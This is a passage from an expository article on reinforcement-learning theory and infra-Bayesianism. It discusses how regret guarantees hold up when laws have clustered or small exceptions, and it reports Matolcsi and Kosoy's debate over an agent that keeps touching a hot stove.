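Clustered exceptions are harder to handle. Suppose the last 100 pairs in every 10,000 are unequal and all the others are equal. Repeating the first bit still earns 9,900 in 10,000 rounds. But during a cluster the chance of an unequal pair is 1, so every law that limits this chance to less than 1 is false. The guarantee falls from 9,900 to zero, although the rule holds as often as before.

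A law that included the schedule would restore the guarantee and even promise 1 per round, but only if the learner's class contained it. If the clusters fall on public holidays and no law in the class includes holidays, the learner has no true law to rely on, even though the exceptions may be obvious to a bystander.

An agnostic learner does well in both cases. After each round it receives feedback on what either guess would have earned, so a standard algorithm keeps its expected regret in hindsight below 59 over 10,000 rounds. Its expected total reward is therefore at least 9,841, wherever the exceptions fall.

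The same reasoning works for any law when there are few actions. Suppose a law M fails in C of T rounds. In the other rounds its best action has an expected reward of at least V(M), so a learner with expected regret of at most R in hindsight can expect to earn at least

(T − C) · V(M) − R.

Each failure causes a loss of at most V(M), whatever the pattern of failures. Kosoy and Pathak point out that Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, handles finitely many arms in polynomial time.

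### Laws about averages

If exceptions can cluster, the natural law to use would be that at most 1% of pairs are unequal on average, but it is hard to say which rounds the average should cover. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) examines two possibilities and finds a problem with each.

The law could use a window of fixed length, such as "at most 100 unequal pairs in every block of 10,000". This fits the example above if the learner treats each block as one round. But suppose the clusters, and the quiet stretches before them, keep doubling in length. The overall share of exceptions can still stay within 1%, but a window of any fixed length will eventually fall entirely inside a cluster, which makes every law of this kind false.

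The law could instead average over the whole game, but then it has to depend on the game's length, and a learner may be unable to test such a law without losing too much. In Matolcsi's example, a stove burns the agent's hand at every touch for half of the agent's life and afterwards turns things to gold. The agent can test this law only by burning itself for half its life. That is a disaster if the law is false, but an agent that never tests the law misses a fortune if it is true. If the gold came after 10,000 touches instead, the test would take only 1% of a million-round game. (Matolcsi's agents discount future losses by a factor γ per round, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the game's length.) Definitions of learnability therefore keep the laws fixed while the game gets longer.

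This objection does not rule out every law about averages. "At most 1% of all pairs are unequal" is also about the whole game, but the agnostic learner already comes within 59 of the 9,900 that the law guarantees. This law is harmless because each round shows what both guesses would have earned, whereas the stove law is dangerous because it makes a large reward depend on a long course of action that the agent may never try. It might be possible to allow laws that limit how often a simple rule fails and exclude laws like the stove law, but it is unclear how to separate the two kinds when the set of actions is large.

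### Small errors everywhere

With many actions, how much loosening a law hurts the learner's performance depends on how far the law must be loosened. The machine with eleven dials made a base payment of exactly h·a, and the optimistic learner discarded every law that a payment contradicted. Now suppose that the base payment can differ from h·a by up to 0.01, and that the difference changes from round to round. The learner discards the best law in its class at the first deviation, and may soon have no laws left.

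A more tolerant learner does well by testing each dial separately. This takes 11 rounds and gives each coordinate of h to within 0.01, so the whole vector is off by at most 0.01 · √11, or about 0.033. If the learner then sets the dials in the measured direction, h·a is at least 0.9994, and the learner receives at least 0.989 in every later round. The deviation replaces the equation with two inequalities, but they are so close together that the learner loses little of the payment. When the law gave only a lower bound on the total payment, finding a setting nearly as good could take 82 million rounds. Two inequalities that are far apart are also a problem, since with deviations of up to 0.3 the 11 tests would reveal almost nothing about the direction of h.

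No published regret bound seems to cover such errors for classes of laws in general, but some existing proofs come close to providing one. Kosoy and Pathak show that, in their linear setting, the reward for an action falls short of what the true law guarantees by at most a constant times the distance between the outcome and what the law allows. Acting on a nearly true law therefore loses little reward.

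A learner that still has to find the law is more vulnerable to its failures. In a game of a million rounds, the simple version of Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm plays 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds and enlarges its ellipsoid of possible outcomes when a block's average falls outside it. Suppose the law fails in 1% of rounds, spread evenly. Since the outcomes lie in a ball of radius 1, each block's average moves by at most about 0.02. The learner enlarges the ellipsoid only a logarithmic number of times, so these shifts cannot accumulate much. The proof appears to still work, with an extra loss per round proportional to the shift.

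If the same 10,000 failures fill a single block, the block's average can lie far from anything the law allows. The learner then adds a false direction to the ellipsoid. Because the ellipsoid never shrinks, the learner may keep treating outcomes that the law excludes as possible. The proof no longer guarantees anything for the remaining rounds.

Appel and Kosoy come closest to a general result in their treatment of infinite classes. They select finitely many laws so that every law in the class is within Hellinger distance ε of a selected one. They then "fatten" each selected law by including every distribution within ε of it, so that at least one fattened law is true even if none of the selected laws is. The fattening adds 8Tε² to the bound on the estimator's total squared error. They can choose ε to be about 1/√T, which keeps this term small.

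The same device could help when the best law in the class is permanently wrong by a fixed ε. The extra term then grows in proportion to T, so the bound on average regret no longer tends to zero. If the decision-estimation coefficient shrinks in proportion to its argument, the bound levels off at a constant times ε, so the guarantee weakens gradually as ε grows. However, the method works only if the error is small after every history and for every action. The misspecification terms in agnostic bounds have a similar weakness.

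The decline is also steep for rare exceptions. If unequal pairs occur independently with probability 0.01, the environment is at a Hellinger distance of about 0.07 from the even-bits law. The extra term allows a root-mean-square estimation error of 0.2 per round, which is 20 times the rate of exceptions. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the term allows an error of 0.02, which is 200 times the rate. During a cluster of exceptions, the distance reaches its maximum of 1, and a law fattened by that much is trivial.

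When each round has a set of valid labels and the learner is shown only one of them, an adversary can make the learner fail in 18% of rounds when the best hypothesis fails in 10%. A better proof therefore could not establish a gentle decline in every setting.

### Unexplained good luck

A law can also be exactly true and still describe the environment too loosely to prevent foolish behaviour. Matolcsi starts from a flaw in the ordinary theory, where each hypothesis is a complete environment. In the example, action Y incurs a loss of 1 and action X incurs none, whatever the agent observes. A policy plays Y as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0, and switches permanently to X at the first deviation. If the observations are independent draws with fixed probabilities for each action, the policy plays Y fewer than 2.2 times on average, so its regret is tiny in every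 such environment. But in an environment that alternates forever, it loses 1 in every round.

The policy could also tolerate a few deviations from the pattern, so a little noise would not protect the agent. A larger class that includes all finite-state environments would cover the alternating sequence, but the policy could then react to a different pattern. Matolcsi uses the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square greater than 1) and a 0 everywhere else. No finite-state environment gives this sequence more than a vanishing probability, so a policy can play Y throughout it and still have low regret on the whole class.

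A law can rule out this flaw. Suppose each observation of a 1 also adds 10 to the loss, and a law requires a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the rest open. Two thirds of positions are open, so an agent that always plays X loses at most about 6.67 per round under this law. Square-free positions make up 6/π², or about 61%, of the total, so the 1s in the square-free sequence add about 6.08 to the loss per round. An agent that always plays Y on that sequence loses about 7.08 per round, which exceeds 6.67, so no policy with low regret against this law can have the flaw.

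The argument depends on how many of the zeros the law accounts for, because the fewer it accounts for, the more the agent can lose without violating its regret bound. A law that requires a 0 only at positions divisible by 4 is also true and informative, but it allows an average loss of 7.5. An agent that plays Y throughout the square-free sequence does better than that, so it has no regret against this law.

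Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The agent has no laws about the weather or about finding money, so it expects the worst from both. One day the rain stops and it finds a coin. Together these are worth more to the agent than an unburnt hand, so its regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove. Matolcsi concedes that the story is somewhat unfair, because a law that explained most of the good luck would restore the protection.

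In the comments on the post, Kosoy answered that an agent touches the stove to explore, since touching it may be useful under some conditions, and that chemists who mixed substances may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi replied that this agent had already burned itself many times, and that it is strange for good weather to remove a guarantee about stoves. Kosoy granted that the regret bound does not rule out the behaviour, but said that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible law recommended it.

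Kosoy also looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude the behaviour. A policy is *robustly optimal* for a law if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when the law includes a little noise. One could require a learner to converge to such a policy for the true law, but several laws can be true at once. Suppose observing q brings a loss of 1, observing p brings none, and the agent can take an action that has no known effect and brings a loss of 0.1. Under the trivial law, the only robustly optimal policy never takes the action. Under a stricter law, the action may produce p instead of q, so the agent should take it. Both laws can be true, and no single policy is exactly optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough class may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never learn that a stove *always* burns.

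Both seem right about different things. The regret bound by itself permits the behaviour, but the optimistic learners in the theorems have no reason to do it. For a choice this simple, regret in hindsight provides the protection that the bound lacks. If touching the stove never brings later benefits, every touch adds the loss from a burn to that regret, regardless of the weather.

### Is the learner too pessimistic?

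Preparing for an adversary seems wasteful if most of what a learner cannot model is harmless. The learner can still give weights to the laws themselves.

Suppose the right lever has an expected reward of 0.5 per pull. A strict law requires the left lever to have at least a 0.6 chance of giving a reward of 1, while a vague law does not constrain the left lever at all. As in the game with Omega, the learner can limit its losses. It pulls the left lever until its total reward falls 10 short of half the number of pulls, then switches to the right. Compared with always pulling the right lever, over 10,000 rounds this plan loses at most 10 under the vague law and gains about 1,000 under the strict one.

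A learner that takes the worst case over both laws together will never try the plan, because it might lose 10. If it instead gives the strict law a weight w and takes the worst case only within each law, it will try the plan when 1,000w exceeds 10(1 − w), that is, when w is above about 1%. The infra-Bayesian agent in the trap experiment by Aryal and colleagues had no such weights, and a weighted mixture of the same hypotheses could have made it less cautious.

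Weights help only if the class contains laws that describe how the world is harmless. Matolcsi doubts that a class with enough detailed laws for this could fit inside an agent much smaller than its environment. Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable. One argument is that a version of Solomonoff induction with bounded computing time almost qualifies, and fails only for reasons of computational complexity that a variation might avoid. Another is that deep learning succeeds in many different domains with simple algorithms, which suggests that some such prior is at work. Kosoy adds that an agent could reason about hypotheses symbolically, as people do, and so consider more of them than it could simulate.
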